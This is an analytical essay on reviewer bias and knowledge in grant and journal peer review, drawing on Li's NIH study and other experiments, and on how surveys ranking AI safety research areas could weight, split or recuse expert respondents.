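Boudreau and colleagues note that the evaluators in their medical school experiment were all accomplished medical researchers, so the distances between them were like those between subfields of one science. The distances are probably similar in a survey of AI safety specialists, such as when an AI control researcher rates interpretability.

But a survey gives its respondents much less to criticize. A grant proposal sets out a plan with methods and a schedule, while a survey item is usually a name and a short description. To find fault with it, a specialist in the area can only draw on remembered failures, and may think of the area's best work instead. The Delphi surveys in the previous section are consistent with this difference. Lane and colleagues' results suggest that ratings should fall when people see one another's scores, but in those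 surveys the importance ratings of broad technologies rose between rounds.

Noticing faults should therefore lower insiders' ratings of narrow items more than broad ones. An insider can easily name problems with a particular interpretability technique, but it is hard to find fault with "interpretability" as a whole.

Machine-learning conferences provide some evidence closer to AI safety, although their reviewers judge finished papers, not research priorities. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) reports that papers were more likely to be rejected when their reviewers were more confident. This looks like the same harshness among experts, but confidence is a poor measure of expertise because a reviewer may be confident simply because a paper is obviously bad.

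The pattern also does not seem to carry over from individual reviewers to whole areas. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The average score a paper needed for an even chance of acceptance ranged from 4.94 for work on models' step-by-step reasoning to 5.75 for work on activation functions, a basic component of neural networks. If expert reviewers made some areas stricter, reviewers should have been more confident in the areas with higher bars, but Xu and colleagues found no link between reviewers' confidence and an area's bar. A surveyor therefore can't assume that areas with more knowledgeable specialists will get harsher ratings from them, or correct the scores on that basis.

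Noticing faults could also lead reviewers to confuse importance with tractability. An insider who knows how slowly the work goes should lower only the tractability rating, but reviewers do not always keep such judgments apart. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers read descriptions of proposals in which the researchers had weakened the method, the applicant's record or both. The reviewers also seemed to mark down the proposals' significance and innovation, although the researchers had not changed those descriptions. If AI safety specialists do the same, knowing that an area is progressing slowly will lower their importance rating too, and multiplying the two ratings will count the same doubt twice.

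## When do reviewers favor work close to their own?

Applicants to the US National Institutes of Health do better when the committee judging them includes influential people who have cited their work. In the medical school competition, by contrast, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals near their own subject. Li, who reported the NIH result, measured bias and knowledge separately by checking the committees' decisions against how the research turned out. Surveys of research priorities can rarely do this.

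### Which applicants Li compared

Li studied the R01, the NIH's main research grant, which averages $1.7 million over three to five years. A committee of working scientists, known as a study section, judges each application. It has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary members, who join as needed. Up to three members, mostly permanent, first read an application and give their opinions. If it passes this stage, the whole committee discusses it and votes anonymously. The NIH's institutes then fund applications in order of average score until their money runs out.

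Li collected 93,558 applications that 36,785 scientists submitted between 1992 and 2005, along with the names of everyone who attended each meeting. About a quarter of the applications won funding. Li counted a committee member as related to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good scientists attract more citations, so an applicant whom several committee members have cited is probably stronger to begin with. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of members had cited. Suppose two permanent members have cited one applicant, and two temporary members have cited another. Permanent and temporary members have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. If applicants cited by permanent members win funding more often, that influence is the most likely reason.

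This comparison would fail if permanent members tended to cite better applicants than temporary members did. But application quality was distributed almost identically among applicants with one related member, whether that member was permanent or temporary. Li also compared the same applicant's results across meetings with different numbers of related members present and reached similar conclusions.

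The estimates probably understate how much an insider helps. Temporary members also argue and vote, so an applicant with a temporary insider gets some benefit that Li's comparison leaves out.

### How Li separated bias from knowledge

Li needed to know how good each application was, including the ones the NIH rejected. This was possible because R01 applicants must show such strong early results that many of them publish the research whether or not they get the grant. Li searched for papers by the same applicant on the same topic as the application, and counted their citations through 2008. For example, an application on brain injury and bone marrow cells would match an article by the same scientist on treating brain injury in rats with such cells.

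Li used only papers published within a year of the committee's meeting, since a grant could hardly fund research that was published that soon. Li also checked whether the funding itself was producing citations. Because the NIH's institutes have different budgets, one of two applications with the same score may be funded and the other not. The measured quality of such applications did not differ detectably.

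A biased insider would raise an applicant's chances of funding whatever the quality of the application, while a better-informed insider would help strong applications and hurt weak ones. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Quality of the application | No related member | Biased insider | Better-informed insider | Insider who is both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the funding line | 30% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
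| At the funding line | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Well above the funding line | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |

An application exactly at the line could go either way, so better information doesn't change its chances on average, and the extra five points there come from bias alone. The insider's knowledge widens the gap between weak and strong applications from 40 points to 60. A weak application does worse with a biased, informed insider than with no insider, so someone who looked only at weak applications would wrongly conclude that insiders are hard on their own area.

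Li estimated both effects with a regression, which in simplified form is:

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × related + *d* × (quality × related)

Here *c* measures bias and *d* measures knowledge. The full version also accounts for how selective each competition was, because better information helps applications above the funding line and hurts those below it, and that line varies by competition.

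### What Li found

NIH committees were both biased toward related applicants and better informed about them. In Li's 2013 draft, each additional related permanent committee member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in the application's quality would have. The link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger for applicants with at least one related permanent member. The effect on funding is smaller, 2.2%, in the article Li published in 2017, according to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*. Since about a quarter of applications succeed, this is roughly half a percentage point.

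That average combines very different results for strong and weak applications. For applications in the top quarter by measured quality, most versions of the analysis show an increase of about one to two percentage points for each additional related permanent member. The bottom quarter shows no detectable change. This is roughly what one would expect if bias and knowledge both help good applications but cancel out for poor ones.

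The benefits of reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Li estimated in the draft that the quality of funded research would have been 2% to 3% lower if committees had treated related applicants like any others. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the published estimate at around 3%. In the published abstract, Li writes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

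The measure of quality is probably the weakest part of the analysis. Only about 14% of the applications matched a paper that anyone had cited, so the measure mostly separates a minority of visibly successful projects from the rest. It is little help in judging whether a committee was right to prefer one ordinary application to another. Committees may also care about qualities that citations miss, such as how useful a result will be to doctors. If related applicants offer more of these qualities, a committee that favored them for that reason would look biased.

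### Favoritism among reviewers with little to gain

Li's committees decided who got grants, but reviewers also favor researchers close to them when no funding is at stake. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues analyzed reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge whether the science is valid and ignore whether it is important or new. Reviewers rate each manuscript from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

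The researchers measured closeness by the number of steps between people in the coauthor network. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, people who only share a coauthor are two steps apart, and so on. Reviewers gave authors about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were. The effect per step is modest, but a former coauthor would give about 0.2 points more than a reviewer three steps away.

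Nepotism does not explain the PLOS ONE result well. Reviewers two steps from an author gave more favorable reviews than reviewers three or more steps away, although neither group had much to gain from helping the author. Nepotism was an obvious explanation for earlier findings that reviewers favor colleagues. In a Swedish competition for medical fellowships, for example, applicants who shared an employer with a reviewer received 0.22 points more on a scale from 0 to 4.

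Teplitskiy and colleagues think the better explanation is that scientists who work near each other belong to the same school of thought. These scientists share views about which methods to trust and which assumptions are safe, so they find each other's papers sound. Such views had plenty of room to affect reviews, because even on validity, reviewers of the same manuscript agreed little more than chance would produce (a reliability of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement).

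Private knowledge is a less likely explanation here than in grant review, because a finished manuscript should contain everything a reviewer needs. But the researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they could not tell whether close reviewers were too kind or distant reviewers too harsh. The same ambiguity arises when experts in a survey rate their own field higher than outsiders do.

Later evidence on grants points in a similar direction, though it concerns other kinds of likeness. Banal-Estañol, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process*, studied awards by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. They found that panel members tend to favor applicants with characteristics similar to their own, or at least to penalize them less. A panel could therefore be hard on everyone and still leave similar applicants with an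 advantage.

### Why close reviewers are sometimes kinder and sometimes harsher

Gallo and colleagues noted three differences that might explain why Li's results conflict with those of the medical school experiment. In the experiment, reviewers did not know who the applicants were, they gave individual scores rather than deciding together, and the researchers measured closeness by subject rather than by citations. Two more studies help show which difference matters.

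| Study | What counted as close | Names | Outcome measured | Closer reviewers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues | Shared subject headings | Hidden | Individual scores | Harsher |
| Gallo and colleagues | Self-rated expertise on the topic | Visible | Individual scores | Harsher |
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Visible | Committee decisions | Kinder |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Steps in the coauthor network | Visible | Individual verdicts | Kinder |

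Only the kind of closeness between reviewers and the people they reviewed fits the results of all four studies. Reviewers were harsher on people who shared their subject and kinder to people they had ties to. Visible names cannot be the whole explanation, because Gallo's reviewers knew who was applying and were still harsher on work they knew well. Committee discussion can't be either, because the PLOS ONE reviewers gave individual verdicts and were kinder to authors close to them.

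People who share a subject include rivals and people who think the usual approach to it is a mistake. People who cite a researcher or write papers with the researcher's coauthors are more likely to approve of that researcher's approach, although scientists sometimes cite work to attack it. *Do interests affect grant application success?* (2022) distinguishes three ways an applicant can be close to a decision-maker: socially, through an employer, or by topic. A reviewer may be close to an applicant in one way and distant in another, and might mark a proposal down for its faults while making allowances for a scientist they respect.

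The medical school experiment supports this reading. Having a coauthor who had published on the disease made no difference to reviewers' scores. Such a coauthor linked reviewers to the subject but not to the applicants, whose names they could not see.

However, applicants for radio telescope time gave better rankings to proposals whose subject was close to their own expertise, which doesn't fit this pattern. The four studies also differ from one another in several ways, so they can't settle the question.

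Another possible reconciliation does not depend on personal ties. Reviewers who know a subject well may give lower scores on average and still get more applications funded, because only the highest scores lead to a grant. Suppose a funder supports any proposal that scores at least 7 out of 10. Outsiders give four proposals 5, 5, 6 and 6, while insiders give the same proposals 3, 4, 5 and 8. The insiders' average is lower (5.0 versus 5.5), but one proposal wins a grant under their scores and none does under the outsiders' scores.

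The evidence for this explanation is mixed. It fits Li's finding that insiders helped mainly the strongest applications, and Franzoni and colleagues' finding that experts greatly overrated some of the proposals they praised most. But the explanation requires insiders' scores to be more spread out than outsiders'. Gallo and colleagues found that they were, while Boudreau and colleagues found no detectable difference.

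Committees may also amplify an insider's enthusiasm. Franzoni and colleagues found that reviewers who knew a topic closely had more influence on funding decisions than other reviewers. They also cite research showing that panels often give their most specialized member the last word on difficult cases. An expert who is hard on most proposals but argues for a favorite could therefore have an effect that would not appear in individual scores.

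Nobody seems to have tested this directly. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), Boudreau, the economist who led the medical school experiment, reviewed 52 published experiments run inside working review systems. They show that evaluations depend systematically on who reviews a submission and what that person knows about it, but they have hardly tested how individual evaluations combine into a decision.

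### What changes when experts rate a whole area

Someone who rates "scalable oversight" on a survey isn't judging a named applicant, so the personal ties in the NIH and PLOS ONE studies should matter less. They may still have some effect, particularly on narrow items. If only two or three laboratories work on a method, anyone in the field who reads its name will think of the people who run those laboratories. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, many of the people invited had written the papers chosen as examples of an area.

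Someone rating a research area also has less to criticize than a grant reviewer does. Together, these differences remove one reason for leniency and one for harshness, so the grant studies alone do not predict whether insiders will rate their own areas higher or lower.

Self-interest makes experts more likely to rate their own area highly, because a high rating helps everyone who works in it, including them. Li quotes an NIH reviewer who described a neurotoxicology specialist's attitude on a committee as "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." Experts make the same kind of judgment about fields when they answer a priority survey.

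Still, the benefit to any one rater may be small. Suppose one of an area's five raters raises their mark from 4 to 5, which lifts the average by 0.2 points, and the funder responds by giving the area an extra $500,000. If 200 researchers share the money equally, the rater gains $2,500 in research funds. If only ten researchers share it, the rater gains $50,000. Deliberate exaggeration therefore benefits a rater most in small areas with few raters, such as AI control, and very little in large ones.

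The PLOS ONE result may be the most relevant one for AI safety because shared convictions don't depend on any such reward. Its reviewers favored work from their own part of the network when they had little to gain and were judging only whether finished research was sound. Importance is a much looser standard than validity and depends on what reviewers think could go wrong with AI, so schools of thought should influence it more.

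Even an effect as small as the one in neuroscience could change a ranking. An effect of 0.11 points on the journal's four-point scale is equivalent to about 0.15 points on a five-point survey scale, so a difference of two steps would amount to about 0.3 points. In the 2025 survey, lowering the scores for weapons evaluations by a quarter of a point on both questions would be enough to move them from second place to ninth. However, the neuroscience figure can't simply be transferred to a survey of AI safety researchers.

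Schools of thought may also cut across research areas. AI safety is a small field, and an interpretability researcher may well have written papers with people who work on evaluations or control. Those coauthors would share much of the researcher's outlook and rate interpretability nearly as highly. A surveyor comparing the two groups would then find a small gap and might conclude that nobody favors their own field, even though both groups overrate interpretability compared with people further away.

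Li's study found that insiders' knowledge outweighed their bias, but the benefit of that knowledge carries over to ranking research areas less well than the bias does. Insiders at the NIH were useful because they could tell good applications from bad ones within their own area. An interpretability researcher who rates "interpretability" gives the whole area a single score and has no individual projects to compare. Knowing which of ten interpretability projects will succeed helps in choosing among them, but deciding whether interpretability deserves more money than model security also requires knowledge of model security.

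Insiders' knowledge should be more useful where a survey splits an area into parts. Respondents who rated the five methods of scalable oversight could use what they knew to compare debate with the other methods, much as NIH reviewers used their knowledge to judge applications. Their knowledge should also help them rate tractability, because insiders know what $10 million buys in their own area. Li's estimate of 2% to 3% is for committees choosing among applications, and there is no reason to expect a similar figure for a ranking of areas.

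A committee can also ignore an insider's advice, whereas a survey that averages everyone's marks takes each one at face value. In Li's model, the committee knows when a reviewer is related to an applicant, and it follows the reviewer's advice only if the bias is small enough for the information to be worth having. But an insider answering a survey has no chance to persuade the other respondents, unless it is a Delphi survey that circulates respondents' reasons.

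Experts may be worse at ranking research areas than at judging proposals for another reason besides partiality. Boudreau concludes that peer review is more reliable for rejecting weak submissions than for ranking strong ones. A list of areas like the one in the 2025 survey has already had some weak options removed, since the surveyors drew it up with experts' advice. A funder who asks specialists to rank the remaining areas is asking for the harder judgment, where honest errors are larger and a small amount of favoritism is more likely to decide which area ranks higher.

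## Should experts' answers count more in their own area?

Insiders know more about their own area and may also favor it. A surveyor can draw on their knowledge through expertise weighting, which counts respondents' answers more in areas they know better. Suppose one interpretability researcher rates the importance of interpretability at 5 and four outsiders give it an average of 3.5. The plain average is 3.8. If the insider's answer counts three times, the average rises to 4.1. Raising insiders' share of the raters from 20% to 43% would give the same figure, so weighting affects an area's score much as recruiting more insiders would.

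For each category, the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues counted only the answers of people who claimed expertise in that category. A surveyor who wants to give other people some weight needs a way to decide how much each person should count.

### Weighting by reputation

The simplest way to weight answers by expertise is to ask respondents how well they know each area. This keeps the survey anonymous, and people seem to have a fair idea of how others see them. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in subjects such as public health, weeds and frogs. After short introductions, participants privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about their subject. The correlation between self-ratings and peers' ratings was 0.85, out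 of a maximum of 1. Weighting by peers' ratings would therefore take more effort and give much the same result.

The participants then answered five to ten questions whose answers the organizers could check. The peers' ratings were not a statistically significant predictor of accuracy in any of the six workshops. After a discussion, the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as that of its most highly regarded member.

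Reputation may still have some value. The groups were too small to detect a modest correlation, and with so few questions, luck affects each person's score a good deal. In most of the workshops, the better-regarded people were somewhat closer to the truth. The average of the six correlations, giving larger workshops more weight, is about 0.18 in their favor, both before and after discussion. A correlation of that size would explain about 3% of the variation in accuracy, which hardly justifies counting anyone's answers three times.

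Confidence is a worse guide to accuracy than expertise. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. Forecasters with expertise in a project's field were no more accurate than others, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Weighting answers by self-rated expertise could also inflate tractability ratings, because in Tichy's technology surveys the people who claimed the most knowledge were also the most optimistic. Respondents may also exaggerate their expertise if they know that a high self-rating gives them more influence.

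A surveyor could use publication records instead, which are harder to inflate, but the evidence on these is mixed. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers predicted whether repeated experiments would confirm the original findings. Those with a higher h-index, which combines how many papers a scientist has published and how often others cite them, made better predictions. But on average the researchers expected a 75% chance of a statistically significant replication, and none of the five studies with results achieved one. Giving more weight to the better forecasters would have improved the average prediction, but not necessarily made it accurate.

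Franzoni and colleagues' study of Danish grant reviews suggests that the subject of a reviewer's papers matters more than the prestige of the journals. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding decisions, but their scores were no better at predicting results. In AI safety, weighting experts by publication count would also favor those in areas that publish heavily, such as interpretability, over those in areas such as model security, where companies have reasons to keep work private.

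### Weighting by accuracy on test questions

Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this in the late 1980s. Its distinctive idea, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), is to treat each expert as a statistical hypothesis that the surveyor can test against facts.

1. The surveyor writes about ten test questions on the experts' own subject. The surveyor knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not.
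2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low figure, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the high one.
3. The surveyor scores the expert's statistical accuracy. Over many questions, the truth should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time.
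4. The surveyor scores how informative the expert is, with higher scores for narrower ranges.
5. The surveyor multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff, and weights the rest in proportion to their combined scores.
6. The surveyor uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

The accuracy score in step 3 is a probability. The surveyor computes

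*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

where *N* is the number of test questions, *p* is the expected share in each of the four ranges, *s* is the observed share, and the sum covers all four ranges. The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large through bad luck. For practical purposes the surveyor reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

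Consider two experts who each answer ten questions. For the first, the truth falls in the four ranges 0, 5, 4 and 1 times. These are close to the expected counts, so *D* is 1.5 and the score is 0.68. The second expert gives ranges that are much too narrow, and the truth falls in them 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so *D* is 15.0 and the score is 0.002. Even if the second expert scored twice as high for informativeness, the first would get almost 200 times as much weight.

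Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* (2018) reviewed 33 uses of Cooke's method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting them by performance gave combined answers that were more accurate and more informative than weighting them equally. Cooke was assessing his own method, but the results came from many separate panels. DellaVigna and Vivalt's study offers some independent support, since forecasters who did well on one project tended to do well on others.

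In a survey of research priorities, such a test could also reduce the weight given to specialists who share the optimism Tichy found. Self-ratings, peer opinion and publication records would not reveal that optimism.

### Why priorities are hard to test

The method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones, as *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) states. Surveyors therefore choose test questions that resemble the real ones as closely as possible. If the real question is how many people will fall ill next year, last year's unpublished figures make a good test. No similar test exists for the importance of an area of AI safety research, because the answer will not be known for years, if ever.

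Colson and Cooke acknowledge a general form of this difficulty, that people turn to experts because other data are missing. But later events can show whether a volcanologist's forecast was right, whereas no one can observe the harm that research prevents.

Survey designers could write test questions about related topics, such as forthcoming results on monitoring. A good score would show that someone understands monitoring and knows the limits of their knowledge, but it would be weak evidence that they can compare the priority of monitoring with that of model security. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), explain that experts judge well in predictable settings with constant feedback, such as chess and weather forecasting, and poorly where outcomes are irregular and slow to arrive. Rating research priorities falls in the second category.

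The same chapter warns against asking experts about values as if they were facts. A specialist who rates interpretability below work on AI-enabled fraud may be more worried about present harms than future ones, and test questions cannot show that this priority is wrong.

Testing experts also poses practical problems. Burgman and colleagues ask who should set the tests. In a field with competing specialties, that choice would be contentious, because evaluation researchers would naturally write questions they can answer themselves. The 2025 survey also had only about five raters per area, so if only a third of them passed Cooke's test, an area's score would rest on one or two people, and one person's partiality could decide it. Respondents might object less than expected, since only one of the 124 people at the workshops refused to have their answers used.

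### Weighting by closeness to the subject

The best evidence for giving close experts more weight comes from the Danish grant reviews, where only their scores predicted results. When a close expert's score was one step worse on a five-step scale, the funded project received about 63% fewer citations and produced 20% fewer publications. On this evidence, a funder choosing between proposals should count close experts' answers more, and perhaps much more.

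However, only 72 reviewers wrote all of those evaluations, the foundation chose which reviewers read which proposals, and the close experts overrated the proposals they liked best. A funder could count these experts' low ratings in full and discount their highest ones. That would be reasonable for grant proposals, but in a ranking of areas it would penalize any area whose specialists have good reasons to rate it highly.

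Chiara Franzoni and Andola Stanaj have since designed an experiment that avoids the problem of who reads what by assigning proposals at random. According to the registration, Franzoni (2025), *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, the researchers find biomedical scientists whose expertise closely matches at least one proposal and loosely matches at least one other. Each scientist receives a proposal of one kind or the other and predicts the project's publications, citations, press coverage and other results. The main outcome is the size of the prediction error. The researchers also plan to compare groups of experts with groups of non-experts, which is directly relevant to how a surveyor should combine answers.

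The trial described in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) was to run until mid-March 2026, and no results appear to be public yet. The comparison will be useful for AI safety because both groups work in the same broad field, as a control researcher and an interpretability researcher do. But with the planned minimum of 490 predictions, the trial can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, about a third of the typical spread in errors. It also concerns the success of single projects, not the importance of whole areas.

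Another recent experiment shows that specialists and generalists look for different things. NASA had collected 101 designs for a robotic arm for Astrobee, a free-flying robot used on the International Space Station. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports how 354 evaluators judged them. An earlier version of the study, Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues (2023), *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?*, describes the method in more detail. The researchers recruited evaluators through a freelancing website, tested their knowledge of robotics, and asked about their work experience. Each evaluator scored ten randomly chosen designs from 1 to 7 for feasibility, novelty and overall quality.

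In the earlier version, which had 374 evaluators, specialists in only robotics or only aerospace scored feasibility about 0.4 points lower than non-specialists. When judging overall quality, they also gave feasibility nearly 30% more weight, and novelty less weight, than non-specialists did. People with expertise in both subjects were just as strict about feasibility but did not discount novelty as much. In the final version, these people rated novelty higher than single-subject specialists did, and people from neighboring fields rated designs higher on both feasibility and novelty.

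The researchers recommend using specialists to screen for feasibility and people who span several fields to spot promising ideas. That advice goes beyond the experiment's evidence, because the researchers had no measure of how good the designs were. The specialists' lower scores might reflect rigor or excessive caution. The experiment shows that the choice of weights would change which designs win, but not that expertise predicts accuracy.

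Someone who has worked on both control and interpretability might be more useful to an AI safety survey than a specialist in either, because they would know both areas and have less reason to favor one over the other.

### How much bias is worth accepting

Insiders' ratings deserve more weight if their knowledge improves accuracy more than their bias reduces it. To see when this happens, suppose insiders rate their area 0.5 points too high on average, and their individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.8. Outsiders are right on average but know less, so their ratings vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.2. These numbers are invented but plausible for a five-point scale.

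A standard measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between a group's mean rating and the area's true merit. For *n* raters who judge independently, it equals the square of the bias plus the square of the spread divided by *n*:

- Insiders: 0.25 + 0.64/*n*
- Outsiders: 1.44/*n*

| Number of raters | Error of insiders' average | Error of outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|
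| 1 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Insiders do better than outsiders with up to three raters, but worse with four or more. A funder who can consult only one or two people about an area should ask specialists in it, but should be much more careful about relying on specialists if 20 people can be consulted.

Adding insiders helps less and less because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If one insider is 0.8 too high and another is 0.8 too low, their errors cancel. But if all insiders are 0.5 too high because they trained in the same tradition or depend on the same grants, their average stays 0.5 too high however many are added. Its squared error can never fall below 0.25, so six outsiders beat any number of insiders. Franzoni and colleagues make the same point about grant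 panels and add that grouping more experts could make the problem worse.

The number of raters at which outsiders start to do better than insiders depends heavily on the size of the insiders' bias. If insiders overrated their area by only 0.25, they would do better than outsiders with up to 12 raters. If they overrated it by 0.9, even a single outsider would do slightly better than a single insider. For a ranking, the part of the bias that differs between areas matters most.

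Using both groups is better than using either. With four insiders and four outsiders, let *w* be the weight on the insiders' average and 1 − *w* the weight on the outsiders' average. The error of the combination is

0.41*w*² + 0.36(1 − *w*)²

which is smallest when *w* = 0.36 / (0.41 + 0.36), or about 0.47. The error is then 0.19, roughly half of what either group achieves alone. The exact weight hardly matters, since any value between 0.3 and 0.65 keeps the error below 0.22. A surveyor who looked only at how consistent the insiders were, and ignored their bias, would give them a weight of 0.69 and get an error of 0.23.

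The best weight on insiders also falls as the survey grows. With 20 people in each group it is about 0.20, because the outsiders' individual errors have mostly canceled out while the insiders' shared bias remains. Outsiders can share errors too. If they all formed their view of interpretability from the same popular article, adding more of them would help much less than it does in the table.

The calculation also assumes that the surveyor knows whose error caused the gap, but the surveyor can't tell this from the ratings alone. In the table below, only who is wrong changes. The gap of 0.5, the two spreads and the four raters in each group stay the same.

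| Insiders overrate by | Outsiders underrate by | Best weight on insiders | Error at the best weight | Error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The same survey results could therefore justify a weight on insiders anywhere from 0.47 to 0.79. For a small panel, a sensible choice is to average each group separately and give the two averages equal weight. This is close to the best choice in the first two cases, and its error in the third is no larger than in the first. Trusting the insiders completely would give an error of 0.41 if they were the ones who were wrong.

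### Asking the two groups different questions

A surveyor could ask insiders about tractability and a broader group about importance, since the two questions call for different knowledge, instead of weighting both ratings the same way. Interpretability researchers deal every week with the salaries, computing costs and unsolved technical problems that determine what $10 million would buy in their area. The amount of harm that solving interpretability would prevent depends on which dangers are most likely and what other safeguards exist, and people across the field can have informed views on that.

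The importance question in the 2025 survey suits this division because it asks respondents to assume that someone has solved the area's problems. In principle, an outsider can answer it without knowing how hard those problems are. Separating the groups would also keep an insider's doubts about an area's progress from lowering both ratings.

The main objection is that insiders may be least reliable on the question they would be asked, because they may share the optimism of Tichy's experts. The NASA specialists were stricter about feasibility than others, but they were judging detailed designs rather than broad areas, so Tichy's result is probably the better guide.

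Insiders' bias can still distort the promise score if it affects only one of the two ratings. An area that deserves 4.0 for importance and 3.5 for tractability should score 14.0, the product of the two. If insiders rate both half a point too high, the area scores 18.0. If outsiders rate importance correctly and insiders rate only tractability, still half a point too high, it scores 16.0, so the split removes half of the error.

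Outsiders may also know too little to judge importance, especially if they work outside AI safety, because importance sometimes depends on technical questions. For example, whether reading a model's internal workings would reveal a plan to deceive people depends partly on how models store such plans, and interpretability researchers know the most about that. Including people outside research would make this problem worse, although it would add the public's view of which harms matter most. ESMT Berlin's *How public judgment is redirecting research priorities* (2025) describes research that found that non-experts' evaluations already influence some funding decisions.

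Cooke's method would be more useful for tractability than for importance, because some forecasts of progress can be checked within a year or two. Weighting insiders' tractability ratings by how well they scored on such forecasts would reduce the influence of overly optimistic insiders.

If a survey asks only insiders about tractability and only outsiders about importance, nobody can calculate an own-field gap for either question. A surveyor who asks everyone both questions can still base the final score on insiders' tractability ratings and the broader group's importance ratings. The surveyor can also publish scores based on the other combinations, so that a funder can see which areas change rank.

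## Should experts sit out the rating of their own area?

Giving insiders' answers extra weight uses what they know but also lets in any favoritism. Recusal avoids the favoritism by leaving out each expert's rating of their own area. An interpretability researcher would still help rank control, evaluations and model security, but would have no say on interpretability. A surveyor can do this in several ways:

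- No rating: respondents skip the questions about their own area.
- An uncounted rating: respondents rate every area, and the surveyor records the ratings of their own areas but leaves them out of the ranking.
- Advice without a vote: respondents explain what people in their area have tried, what it cost and what failed, and then others rate the area.

If experts rate their own area but those ratings aren't counted, the surveyor can still measure the own-field gap, though experts who know this may answer carelessly. Letting experts advise without voting keeps more of their knowledge, but they can still write a glowing account of their area. The NIH has a similar role for people who can't attend a meeting. Under its *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012), "mail reviewers" send in critiques and initial scores but do not join the discussion or give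 a final score.

### What grant agencies count as a conflict

Most funders' conflict rules concern ties to particular people, institutions or money. In guidance updated in November 2026, the NIH distinguishes two levels of conflict. Reviewers with an "out of the meeting" conflict, such as a major role in one of the applications, cannot serve on the committee. Reviewers who work at the applicant's institution or have collaborated with the applicant in the past three years have an "out of the room" conflict. They can serve but cannot see, discuss or score that application.

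Research funders usually don't treat sharing a subject as a conflict of interest. The NIH says that working in the same scientific area generally isn't one. The US National Science Foundation's *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest* covers finances, employers, relatives, collaborators and former advisers, but doesn't mention shared subjects. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, acknowledges in its *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists* that people in the same field may know each other, but still lets them assess applications.

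Some European funders come closer to treating a shared subject as a conflict of interest. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, decides case by case whether someone with a project on a closely related topic may review a proposal (*Guidelines for Avoiding Conflicts of Interest*, 2010). The European Research Council (ERC) counts scientific rivalry or hostility with the applicant as a conflict. These rules mainly guard against reviewers marking down a competitor, and would not exclude someone for overrating a whole field.

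Agencies have good reason to let reviewers compare single applications in their own subject, because they choose reviewers for their knowledge of it. Ranking whole areas is different, since the budget of each specialist's area may depend on the result.

Recusal also works less well when the areas being rated compete with each other. A recused interpretability researcher can still help interpretability by giving a rival area, such as evaluations, a lower score. If eight of 20 respondents each took half a point off a rival area, its average would fall by 0.2. Wellcome, a British charity that funds research, has a stricter rule for a similar situation. Its *Conflicts of interest policy* requires committee members to leave the room if they work in an applicant's department, but to miss the whole meeting if they have applied to the same scheme themselves. Applying the second rule to a ranking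 of research areas would exclude every specialist.

### What the loss of insiders would cost

Li estimated that the quality of NIH-funded research, measured by citations, would fall by 2% to 3% if committees excluded closely linked reviewers. Recusal might do less harm to a survey, because rating "interpretability" as a whole requires little of the insiders' skill at telling strong applications from weak ones.

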